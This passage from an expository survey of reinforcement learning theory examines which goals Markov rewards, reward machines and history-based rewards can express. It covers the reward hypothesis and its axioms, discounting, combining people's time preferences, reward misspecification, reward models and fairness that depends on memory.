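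Another option is to learn in the limit. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that approximately solves a series of discounted problems, and its policies converge to an optimal one for any ω-regular objective. But the agent never knows whether its current policy is close to optimal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes earlier methods with optimality guarantees as impractical, because they need too many samples and nobody knows how to choose their key settings. It presents a provably optimal algorithm that learns from fewer samples.

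Other recent work focuses on reaching a goal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers only environments without maximal end components, the largest regions in which an agent could stay forever. It cites PAC guarantees by Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee that account for the expected distance to the goal. This measure suits the example with two environments, which was difficult because the goal could be arbitrarily far away.

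### Tasks with a deadline

Most practical tasks have a deadline, which removes the problem with discounting. If Alice only needs the robot to stay for 1,000 steps, it succeeds with probability 0.90 when α is 0.0001 and 0.37 when α is 0.001. The probability of success now changes gradually with the policy.

With a deadline, a reward machine can express every objective that averages some number over runs. Suppose each run lasts H steps and Alice assigns a number u to each complete run. Because H is fixed, a finite machine can store everything that affects u. It gives no reward until the last step and then gives u/γᴴ⁻¹. The discount at that step is γᴴ⁻¹, so the policy's value equals the expected value of u.

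With a deadline, a reward machine can express risk aversion, but it has to store the running total and the number of steps so far. If the agent earns a whole-number reward from 0 to 10 at each of 100 steps, there are about 50,000 combinations, which is too many to draw by hand but easy for a program to generate. No reward machine can express an objective that cannot be written as an average over runs, with or without a deadline.

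Markov rewards fail even for simple deadline tasks. Consider an environment with one state and two actions, "visit" and "wait", and an agent that visits with probability p at each step. Under a Markov reward, the agent's value is linear in p, so no mixture can be better than both always visiting and always waiting. But for a task such as "visit, then wait", both of these policies always fail, while every mixture has some chance of success. The same problem arises for "visit exactly k times", with k between 1 and H − 1, and for a task where each visit earns 1 but a run with more than k visits earns nothing.

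The table applies these arguments to seven types of task. The first three types and risk aversion have a deadline, and the environment's state does not contain the information the reward depends on. Answers marked "published" rest on a published proof, and those marked "derived" follow from the arguments here.

| Task | Markov reward | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence: "A, then B" | No: a mixture of actions can succeed where each action alone fails (derived) | Yes: it stores which stage the agent has reached (published) |
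| Bounded count: "exactly k visits" | No: same reason (derived) | Yes: it stores the count up to k + 1 (published) |
| Budget for each run | No: same reason (derived) | Yes: it stores the amount spent, if costs come in whole units (published) |
| Limit on an average | No: only a fixed weighted sum of the rewards could work, and it misranks policies (published) | No: with a single choice, its value is a straight line in p and cannot peak at the limit (derived) |
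| Strict priority | No: it must rank policies exactly as the top priority does, so it cannot break ties (published) | No: no numerical score can express it (published) |
| Risk aversion: expected utility of the total | No: it can only rescale the original return, for discount factors of at least 0.5 (published) | Yes: it stores the running total and pays the utility at the end (derived) |
| Abilities: "always be able to return" | Only separately for each known environment (published) | Only separately for each known environment: identical runs earn identical rewards, whatever else was possible (derived) |

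## What the results imply for the reward hypothesis

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, the expected total of a single number can capture every goal. The hypothesis leaves open what that number may depend on and how the agent should discount it, so it has at least three versions, each stronger than the one before:

1. Every goal has a scalar reward, which may depend on the whole history.
2. Every goal has a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may differ from step to step.
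3. Every goal has a Markov reward with the same discount factor at every step.

The reward hypothesis has a history-based, a Markov and a fixed-discount version. All three are false if a goal can be any ranking of policies, because no numerical score can express the strict priority of one aim over another. A more useful question is which goals each version is true of, and Bowling and colleagues answer it for the history-based and Markov versions.

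### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues describe goals without mentioning any environment. A *history* is a finite sequence of observations, each followed by an action. A goal is a preference between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories of length n is at least as good for every n from some point onwards. This rule covers long-run averages as well as totals.

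Some goals cannot be expressed even as preferences between finite histories. Whether an agent visits A infinitely often cannot be determined from any finite history. Preferences between histories also cannot capture the goal of remaining able to return to the start, because two robots can behave identically when only one of them could have returned.

For goals that fit, the theorem is that some Markov reward, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each kind of step, reproduces the preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

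| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other | "Promote happiness and justice", if some gains in one are not comparable with gains in the other |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | "Do what the majority prefers" |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better | "Go as fast as possible, but keep expected harm at or below 0.2" |
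| Continuity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y | "Put safety strictly before speed" |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | "Take a different action from last time" |

The first four are the classical axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility.

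Completeness requires a designer either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that some experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may have no common measure. A small improvement to one option can show whether the two are tied or incomparable. If the designer were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, she would prefer a slightly better walk to the same breakfast. If she still cannot say which is better, the original two were not tied.

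Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

The delivery robot with a limit on expected harm shows how a goal can break independence. On its own, the fast route (speed 1, harm 1) exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the slow route (0 for both) is better. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the robot will have to take the slow route whatever it chooses. Choosing the fast route then gives an expected harm of 0.2, which is within the limit, and an expected speed of 0.2 instead of 0. The fast route is now the better choice, even though both options were mixed with the same alternative.

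Strict priority, such as ranking safety above speed, conflicts with continuity. Continuity requires some mixture of a quick delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as a slow delivery, but no mixture is. Any chance of injury, however small, makes the mixture worse than the slow delivery, and with no chance of injury it is better.

### From preferences to rewards

The four classical axioms are enough for a history-based reward. The first step is to turn preferences into numbers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) illustrate this with a small set of outcomes in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the designer is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity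 guarantees that such a p exists, and independence ensures that a lottery is worth the expected utility of its outcomes.

When the outcomes are histories, these utilities are enough to define the history-based reward described earlier. The reward for each step is the increase in utility from adding that step to the history so far. Suppose a risk-averse designer values a run at the square root of the money it earns. Earning 1 is worth √1 − √0 = 1 at the start, but only √101 − √100 ≈ 0.05 if the agent already has 100. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, so the history-based version of the hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the classical axioms. But this is a weak claim, because such a reward may require a complete record of the past.

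Temporal indifference removes the need for that record. Let t be a step, let A and B be lotteries, and write tA for "t, then A". The axiom requires that each t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

The axiom takes this roundabout form because it has to refer only to preferences, without assuming that utilities exist. Once they do, setting the expected utilities of the two gambles equal and rearranging gives

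u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

If γ(t) is 1, the designer does not care which of two equally likely futures the agent has to wait one step longer for.

The rest of the proof takes two lines. Choose the scale so that the empty history has a utility of 0, let B be the empty history, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A).

If we apply this to each step in turn, we can write the utility of any history as a discounted sum of the numbers r(t), none of which depends on what came before.

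Square-root utility breaks this axiom. Suppose step t earns 100. Earning 1 more adds 1 to utility without that step and about 0.05 after it, so γ(t) would have to be about 0.05. But earning 300 more adds 17.3 without the step and 10 after it, so γ(t) would have to be 0.58. The "exclusive or" task also breaks the axiom. Neither action is better on its own, but action 2 is better after action 1. No γ(t) can account for this, because a difference of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

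For goals that satisfy all five axioms, Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the reward and the discounts. The designer only needs to evaluate each step t once alone and once repeated, since u(tt) = r(t) · (1 + γ(t)). With 10 observations and 4 actions, that means evaluating 80 short histories. Repeating a step with zero reward doesn't determine γ(t), so the designer can instead evaluate that step followed by one with nonzero reward.

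Risk aversion can violate either independence or temporal indifference, depending on its form. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues say it violates independence, citing the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. If we remove an 89% chance of one million from both options, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Square-root utility cannot produce this pattern because it satisfies independence.

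A penalty on variance breaks independence. Suppose a designer values a lottery at its mean minus four times its variance. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but a coin toss between 1 and 0 is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, less than the certain 0. Bowling and colleagues use a goal of this type as an example. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to temporal indifference and propose adding the first reward to the state. A Markov reward can then make the right policy optimal, but it still can't rank all the other policies correctly, because the preferences break independence.

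### What a fixed discount rules out

The theorem lets the discount factor differ between steps, but most reinforcement learning uses a single one. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that using a single discount factor is a real restriction. In its example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, a middle or a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Walking forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle one and 100 on the low one.

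Suppose that starting on the middle path and jumping down at once is worth 80, while walking one step there first makes it 70. From the high path, going down as fast as possible is worth 70, and walking one step first makes it 60. With a fixed discount factor γ, a step along the middle path must have the reward 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. Walking forever is then worth

(70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) on the middle path and (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) on the high path.

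The first expression is larger by 10, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, the two values are −20 and −30. But the designer prefers the high path by 50. If the discount can vary, the conflict disappears. A reward of 25 with a discount of 0.5 on the high path, and a reward of 0 with a discount of 0.875 on the middle path, reproduce all of these values.

Pitis also proves that, for any fixed γ, some Markov reward gives the optimal policy its correct value in every state. In the cliff example, that reward correctly makes the agent jump down at once, and its only error is to misrank two policies that are far from optimal. Pitis considers this error potentially serious because an agent may never find the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the same argument for ranking all policies correctly, and both versions have the same weakness.

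Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier sets of axioms, which differ in what the designer compares and in how the past may affect the future.

| Source | What the designer compares | Main addition to the classical axioms | Value of a step and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A state together with a policy to follow from it | Dynamic consistency: preferences between plans are the same before and after the next action | Reward + factor × rest; the factor may exceed 1 |
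| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite runs | Memorylessness: the past does not change which future is better | Reward + factor × rest; the factor may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite runs | Additivity: the past does not change how much better one future is than another | Reward + rest |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories of observations and actions | Temporal indifference | Reward + factor × rest; the factor lies between 0 and 1 |

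Memorylessness implies a discount factor, although it looks much weaker than temporal indifference because its definition doesn't include one. If putting a step in front of every lottery leaves their ranking unchanged, the utilities before and after must be related by a positive multiple and a constant, because the classical axioms determine utility only up to those two changes. The multiple is the discount factor and the constant is the reward.

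A factor above 1 means that later events matter more after a certain step than they would have without it. Some economists excluded this because utility would grow without limit if the agent repeated the step forever. Pitis replies that some steps cannot be repeated. A chess player cannot repeat the same pawn move, for example, so nobody needs to assign a utility to repeating it forever. He requires only that discounting prevails in the long run.

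He also has a reason for not starting from preferences between runs. Suppose an agent takes a serious risk and gets away with it. The designer must decide whether to judge the run only by what happened or also by what could have happened. A preference between histories can account for the risk only if the history records it.

### Combining people who discount differently

A variable discount does not help when a robot serves two people who discount the future at different rates. Suppose one discounts by 0.9 per step and the other by 0.5, and the robot gives them equal weight. If both value an event equally when it happens immediately, its average weight t steps ahead is (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2, which gives 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.43 for t = 0 to 3. A fixed discount would keep the ratio between successive weights constant, but here the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81 and approaches 0.9. A discount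 that depends on the state or the action cannot reproduce this if the robot is in the same state and takes the same action at every step.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives an example with a single state in which an agent either works or plays at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the two discounted totals.

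| Step | Playing is worth | Working is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.2187 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2. Always working is worth 3, and always playing 1. But an agent that recalculates at every step as if it were step 0 plays every time and gets only 1. To follow the best plan, it has to know that it has already played. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so no Markov reward can make this plan the only optimal one.

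Pitis turns the example into an impossibility theorem. He assumes that each person's preferences and the combined preferences satisfy the classical axioms and dynamic consistency, that the robot is indifferent whenever everyone is, and that everyone's preferences count for something. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values. Delaying everything by one step multiplies one person's part of the sum by 0.9 and the other's by 0.5. But dynamic consistency requires the delay to multiply the whole sum by a single factor. That factor would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5, so the assumptions cannot all hold.

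Each person's goal satisfies all five axioms, while the combined goal satisfies the classical four but violates temporal indifference. Suppose a plan is better than the alternative by 1 for the patient person and worse by 1 for the impatient one, so the two tie on average. If both plans start one step later, the average difference becomes (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, so the first plan is now better on average.

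The remedy is to add each person's current weight to the state. After each step, the robot multiplies a person's weight by that person's discount, so the weights after one step are 0.9 and 0.5. A reward machine can approximate this with finite memory. If the robot discounts everything by 0.9, the reward for playing at step t has to be 0.5 × (5/9)ᵗ, which is different at every step. But if a machine counts ten steps and gives no reward for playing after that, the error in the value of any plan is less than 0.001.

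The result is consistent, but it may not be fair. After ten steps, the patient person has 357 times as much weight as the impatient one, who may reasonably object because they are still as impatient as they were at the start. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights drift back towards their current values, which gives up some consistency. In a variant of his example, the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps. If it mixes in 2% of the current weights at each step, its behaviour is worth 3.198 by the standards of the first step, while the best plan by those standards is worth 3.2.

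### Enlarging the state

The standard reply to examples like these is that "Markov" is relative to the state, so the designer can add the relevant part of the past to the state, as a reward machine does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this for preferences that need memory, and Bowling and colleagues explain how it fits their theorem. The designer may observe more than the agent does, and those observations can include the state of a finite machine.

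In the "exclusive or" task, suppose each step also records the agent's previous action. "Take 2 after 1" and "take 2 after 2" are then different steps, with values of 1 and 0. The utility of a history is the sum of the values of its steps, so putting the same step in front of two histories adds the same amount to both and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Temporal indifference therefore holds with a factor of 1. However, the axiom also covers impossible sequences, such as taking action 1 and then recording action 2 as the previous action. Bowling and colleagues therefore propose a variant that applies only to sequences the machine can produce.

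Pitis's 2019 paper gives a general construction that treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same environment state and leave the designer with the same preferences over future policies. By definition, preferences in the enlarged environment no longer depend on the past. But the number of new states may be infinite, as in the task where the robot must return as many boxes as it took.

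An enlarged state of this kind always exists, because in the worst case the state can be the whole history. But if any enlargement is allowed, the Markov version of the hypothesis adds little to the history-based one. It is informative only when combined with an account of who knows what to add to the state and how large the enlarged state is.

The designer has to know which past events matter, which requires understanding the goal in some form other than a reward. As with any reward machine, someone must also supply a labelling function, and the agent must be able to access or infer the added state.

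The memory needed ranges from two non-terminal machine states for fetching coffee to about 50,000 for risk aversion over 100 steps. The reply is therefore convincing for tasks like the coffee delivery, where the memory is small and easy to specify. For the others, most of the work of expressing the goal is in building the state rather than choosing the reward.

Even a variable discount can make the rewards an agent receives for a given transition depend on its past. When the designer and the agent are separate, Bowling and colleagues let the designer send rewards that are already discounted. After three steps on the high path of the cliff, for instance, the designer multiplies every further reward by 0.5³ = 0.125. The agent can still choose well without knowing this number, because it scales all future rewards equally.

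Enlarging the state can fix only violations of temporal indifference. A reward that depends on the entire history still requires the other four axioms, so no amount of memory lets it express incomparable values, majority cycles, limits on averages or strict priorities.

### Are the excluded goals irrational?

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that goals which violate the classical axioms are confused, so it doesn't matter if rewards cannot express them. Human behaviour often violates the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence that human goals do, since people may pursue coherent goals badly.

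The defence is most persuasive for transitivity. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each exchange and could keep trading in a circle until they ran out of money. If a majority has such preferences, the designer can't follow the rule "do what the majority prefers" and needs another voting rule in any case.

The case for the completeness axiom is much less persuasive. A designer who cannot compare some gain in happiness with some loss of justice has not made a mistake. She may want the agent to leave such choices to her, but a scalar reward will always either favour one side or treat the two as exactly equal. A systematic theory is possible without this axiom, since Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

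Recent work makes it hard to call preferences irrational for violating continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying the other three classical axioms have a utility that is a list of numbers. The designer compares two lists by the first entry that differs, as a dictionary orders words. If the preferences are also memoryless, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. The matrix lets lower priorities depend on higher ones but not the reverse.

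Their main example has one infinitely bad outcome. Any lottery that contains the slightest chance of it is worse than every lottery that does not. Two numbers are then enough: the probability of staying safe, minus 1, and the expected utility with unsafe runs counted as zero. Suppose a safe step with reward r leads to a future that stays safe with probability q and has a second number v. Together they are worth

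(q − 1, q·r + γ·v).

The reward r counts only in runs that stay safe, so a step with a reward of 5 adds only 4.5 to the expected total if there is a 10% chance of disaster later.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such problems, like ordinary ones, have a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, whereas constrained problems may not. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every number in the list, but in their own example the probability of staying safe is not discounted. One can reach the same conclusion for that case by first keeping only the actions in each state that give the best chance of staying safe, and then solving an ordinary discounted problem with the remaining actions.

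A goal with such well-behaved solutions is hardly incoherent, but it may be unwise. If every route carries a slightly different risk, the second priority never affects the choice, and a delivery robot would accept any delay to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion chance of an accident. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon, but suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox as a possible use.

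Independence is the most disputed case. Bowling and colleagues defend a weaker principle that follows from it, which they call *sequential consistency*. Under this principle, what is best after a given history should not depend on whether that history was certain or only one of several possibilities. Limits on averages violate this. Suppose a delivery robot picks its route by tossing a coin weighted to come up "fast" one time in five, and the coin comes up "fast". If the robot then reapplied the limit, it would refuse the fast route, because the expected harm has risen from 0.2 to 1. This looks like a flaw in the goal for a single robot, but when a company sends out a hundred robots under a shared emissions budget, it makes good sense that what one robot may do depends on what the others are doing.

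Fairness raises a similar problem. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two equally ill patients. Giving it to either patient is equally good, so by independence a coin toss between them is as good as choosing one. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. A designer can restore independence by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. As with enlarging the state, the designer still has to work out what matters in order to include it.

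Temporal indifference is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. Pitis's result on combined preferences shows that two people can each satisfy it while a fair compromise between their preferences does not.

### Is scalar reward enough for intelligence?

A related dispute concerns intelligence rather than goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead potential thieves. AlphaZero received +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing, and learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for each.

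Silver and colleagues distinguish this proposal from the reward hypothesis, which requires a reward for every goal. Their proposal requires only that pursuing some simple reward in a rich environment produces intelligent abilities, and they expect that many different rewards would do. Reducing hunger, for example, may be enough to make a squirrel clever. The theorems about inexpressible goals, such as strict priorities, therefore do not refute the proposal.

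"Reward Is Enough" also claims that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. This would be wrong for Markov rewards in general, but the paper lets the environment compute the reward from the entire history, so it is committed only to the history-based version of the claim. A scalar reward that depends on the entire history can represent square-root utility and people with different discount rates, but it still cannot represent strict priorities or limits on averages.

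Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents need vector rewards. One of their arguments is that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose three policies achieve totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so the balanced policy is never selected. But a coin toss between the first two achieves (5, 5) on average, which is better on both objectives. The argument therefore applies only if the agent is not allowed to randomise or if balance matters within each run. In the second case, a history-based scalar reward can express the goal by giving the lower of the two totals at the end of the run.

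Their point about strict priorities is sound. They also argue that vector rewards are more general because a scalar is a vector with one entry. That is true, but vectors do not determine a choice without a rule for comparing them. If that rule satisfies the classical axioms, a single number would have been enough, so the argument still depends on whether the axioms are acceptable.

The evidence from biology is suggestive but weaker than Vamplew and colleagues claim. They note that animals have separate drives for food, water, salt and company, and conclude that no single reward signal could combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours. Pitis's theorem supports the more limited conclusion that a Markov reward cannot consistently combine drives with different discounts, but that a scalar reward can if the agent remembers one extra number for each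 drive.

Another of their arguments does not depend on what rewards can express. An agent that receives only speed minus twice the harm cannot tell whether a low reward came from going slowly or from causing damage. If the designer later weights harm five times as much as speed, the agent has to learn again from new experience. An agent that has recorded speed and harm separately can recalculate which of the policies it knows is best. This is a good reason to keep objectives separate during learning, even for a designer whose preferences satisfy all five axioms.

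## Misspecification caused by a reward language that is too weak

People usually explain a misspecified objective by its numbers: the designer paid too much for one thing or forgot to penalise another. The results on what rewards can express point to a different cause, because for some tasks there are no right numbers to choose. Reward machines remove many of these cases, but they depend on labels, which may be false. An objective can therefore go wrong in three ways:

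- *wrong numbers*: some reward in the chosen formalism expresses the task, but the designer wrote a different one;
- *a weak language*: no reward in the formalism expresses the task;
- *wrong inputs*: the reward is right, but it receives false information about what happened.

Adjusting the reward values fixes errors in those values, but not a reward language too weak to express the task or wrong inputs to the reward function. This is easy to miss because all three problems can produce similar misbehaviour.

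### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has five cells in a row: a coffee machine, two empty cells, the start and the office. A robot moves one cell left or right per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward may depend only on the robot's position and its move. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, so going straight there has a return of 1.

Suppose first that Alice wants the robot to go straight to the office, but the reward still contains a bonus of 0.3 for entering the coffee cell, left over from an earlier task. The robot can collect this bonus on its third step. By stepping off the cell and back on, it can then collect it again every two steps. A bonus of c is worth

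c (0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + …) = 0.81c/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.3c

to a robot that does this forever. For c = 0.3 that is 1.28, so the robot never goes to the office. Here the numbers are wrong and better ones exist, since any bonus below 0.23 makes going straight to the office optimal again.

Suppose Alice wants the robot to fetch coffee first. The detour takes seven steps, so the reward at the office is worth only 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, compared with 1 for going straight there, and the robot skips the coffee. If Alice adds a bonus c for stepping on the coffee cell, the detour is better when 0.53 + 0.81c > 1, or c > 0.58 approximately. But with a bonus that large, stepping on and off the coffee cell forever is worth about 2.5, more than either route to the office.

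| Behaviour | No bonus | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 0.6 | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee, then go to the office | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 0.53 |
| Step on and off the coffee cell forever | 0 | 0.85 | 2.56 | 0 |

Alice could change other numbers too. She could penalise leaving the coffee cell, charge for every step or pay more at the office. To see that none of this helps, let r be the reward for entering the office and L the discounted reward for one round trip from the start to the coffee machine and back, which takes six steps. Skipping the coffee is worth r, and delivering it is worth L + 0.9⁶r. A robot that repeats the round trip forever gets L + 0.9⁶L + 0.9¹²L + …, or L/(1 − 0.9⁶). Therefore

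J(deliver) = 0.47 · J(repeat the round trip) + 0.53 · J(skip)

under every Markov reward on positions. Delivering is a weighted average of two behaviours that Alice doesn't want, so it can never be better than both. The underlying problem is that the robot must go left from the start cell when it has no coffee and right when it has some, while the reward for each move is the same in both cases.

A reward machine with two non-terminal states, "no coffee" and "coffee", solves the problem. Entering the coffee cell moves the machine from "no coffee" to "coffee". Entering the office ends the run and gives a reward of 1 in the "coffee" state and 0 in the "no coffee" state. Delivering by the shortest route is then the only optimal behaviour. The robot must also have access to the machine state, or it cannot tell which way to go from the start.

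A reward machine can still fail if its inputs are wrong. Suppose there is a mug in the cell next to the start, and the robot's camera mistakes it for the coffee machine. The robot steps left, turns round and enters the office on its third step, for a return of 0.81, compared with 0.53 for a real delivery. Raising or lowering the reward for deliveries doesn't fix this, because the false delivery earns the same reward four steps sooner.

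### Telling the faults apart

If only the numbers in a reward are wrong, some adjustment will correct the behaviour, but if the reward language is too weak, every adjustment replaces one wrong behaviour with another, as when the robot in the corridor goes from skipping the coffee to circling it. After only a few attempts, a designer cannot tell whether suitable numbers don't exist or are just hard to find. In a small, known environment, Abel and colleagues' linear program either finds a suitable Markov reward or proves that none exists.

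A simpler test is to ask Alice what a single transition should be worth. If she answers that entering the office is worth 1 with coffee and 0 without, she needs a reward with memory. In recorded runs, the same problem appears when one transition has different rewards on different occasions, which Hyde and Santos call a reward conflict. Conflicts suggest that the reward language is too weak but don't prove it, because random rewards also cause them.

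When the inputs are wrong, the reward the system computes does not match what an observer sees. For example, the robot with the mug scores very well even though it has no coffee. Finding the cause requires comparing the labels with what happened.

Donnelly and colleagues present their more expressive machines as a way to reduce misspecification, and they are right when the cause is a reward language that is too weak. But a richer language also gives the designer more conditions to get wrong, and each condition needs a reliable label.

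### Reward models that score each step separately

In many applications, developers train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would judge an agent's behaviour, instead of writing the reward by hand. They then train the agent to get high predicted ratings. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that such models typically assume that a person judges each step independently and adds up the scores. This assumption limits the model to Markov rewards, so its reward language is weak however much data it receives.

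The assumption is doubtful for two reasons. First, a person who watches a whole video clip may care about the order of events, as Alice does in the corridor. Second, people's judgements have biases that depend on history. Under the "peak-end rule", for example, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A reward model should reproduce Alice's concern for order, but it is less clear that it should reproduce a bias that she would reject on reflection.

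Early and colleagues tested how much a model loses by having no memory. In four of their five tasks, an agent moves around a plane and earns rewards in a treasure zone, and the state contains only the agent's position.

- In "Timer", each step in the zone costs 1 during the first 50 steps and pays 1 after that.
- In "Moving", the zone slides left and right.
- In "Key", the treasure pays nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
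- In "Charger", the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

The fifth task, based on a lunar landing game, requires the agent to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, take off again and hover.

Four models learned to predict the reward for each step from recorded runs labelled only with their total scores. One model scored each step separately. The other three used a recurrent network, which carried just two numbers forward from each step to the next as memory. On the Key task, the mean squared error of the predicted totals was 7.76 for the model without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the models with it.

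The difference is large even compared with the effect of bad data. Early and colleagues swapped a growing share of the scores between runs in the four treasure tasks. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before their best memory model was as inaccurate as the memoryless model with perfect data.

They then trained agents on the rewards from the models with memory and gave the agents the two stored numbers as part of the state. With the best model, the agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and the true hidden information, and on two tasks they did better. Agents given the true rewards but only the ordinary state did badly, which agrees with the corridor example, where the robot needs the machine state as well as the right reward. Having some form of memory was not enough by itself, since only one of the three designs produced agents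 that reliably learned to hover in the lunar landing task.

A program generated all the scores in these experiments, and the experimenters chose tasks that require memory. The results therefore show how much worse a memoryless model does when judgements depend on history, but not how often human judgements depend on it.

### Learning rewards from demonstrations

The same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) tested two standard methods in the office grid. Both learned to reach a location while avoiding obstacles, but failed on all four tasks with several stages: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting A, B, C and D in order.

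The corridor suggests why more demonstrations would not have helped. One standard method looks for a policy whose discounted counts of visits to each place match the expert's. In the corridor, an expert who delivers coffee has exactly the same discounted counts as someone who never delivers anything, but flips a weighted coin at the start and either repeats the round trip forever (with probability 0.47) or skips the coffee (with probability 0.53).

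Saqur and colleagues' own method first searches for a small automaton that helps predict which labels will follow which. It then marks each step of the demonstrations with the automaton's state and fits a reward to every combination of automaton state and position. The method learned all four tasks, but the experimenters supplied the propositions and the labelling function.

### Fairness that depends on earlier decisions

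Whether it is fair to give someone the next item often depends on who received the previous ones. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, one at a time. If the state doesn't record how many doughnuts each child has had, a memoryless policy has the same probabilities at every step. The best it can do is choose each child with equal probability, and the chance that each ends up with eight doughnuts is then only about 3%. An agent with memory can give the doughnuts to the children in turn.

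The timing of a fairness assessment also matters. In another example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, the first country gets all its doses in the first two months. Under the other, both get 10,000 doses every month. The totals are the same, but the second plan is fairer when assessed monthly. To reward fairness once a month, the memory must also track how much of the month has passed.

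Alamdari and colleagues determine when a finite memory is enough. They represent how well everyone is doing as a list of numbers, such as how many doughnuts each child has received so far. A finite memory can keep track of this list if and only if the list has finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each one. This is essentially the condition for a reward machine to exist. An unlimited count of doughnuts fails it because the count has infinitely many possible values.

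In practice, the process ends, but the memory can still be enormous. In one of their simulations, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps while five customers come and go at random. There are about 97 million possible combinations of doughnut counts. The reward at each step is the sum of log(1 + doughnuts received) over the customers, so a doughnut adds more when it goes to someone who has had fewer. If the agent gives it to a customer who isn't there, the doughnut is wasted and the reward is 0.

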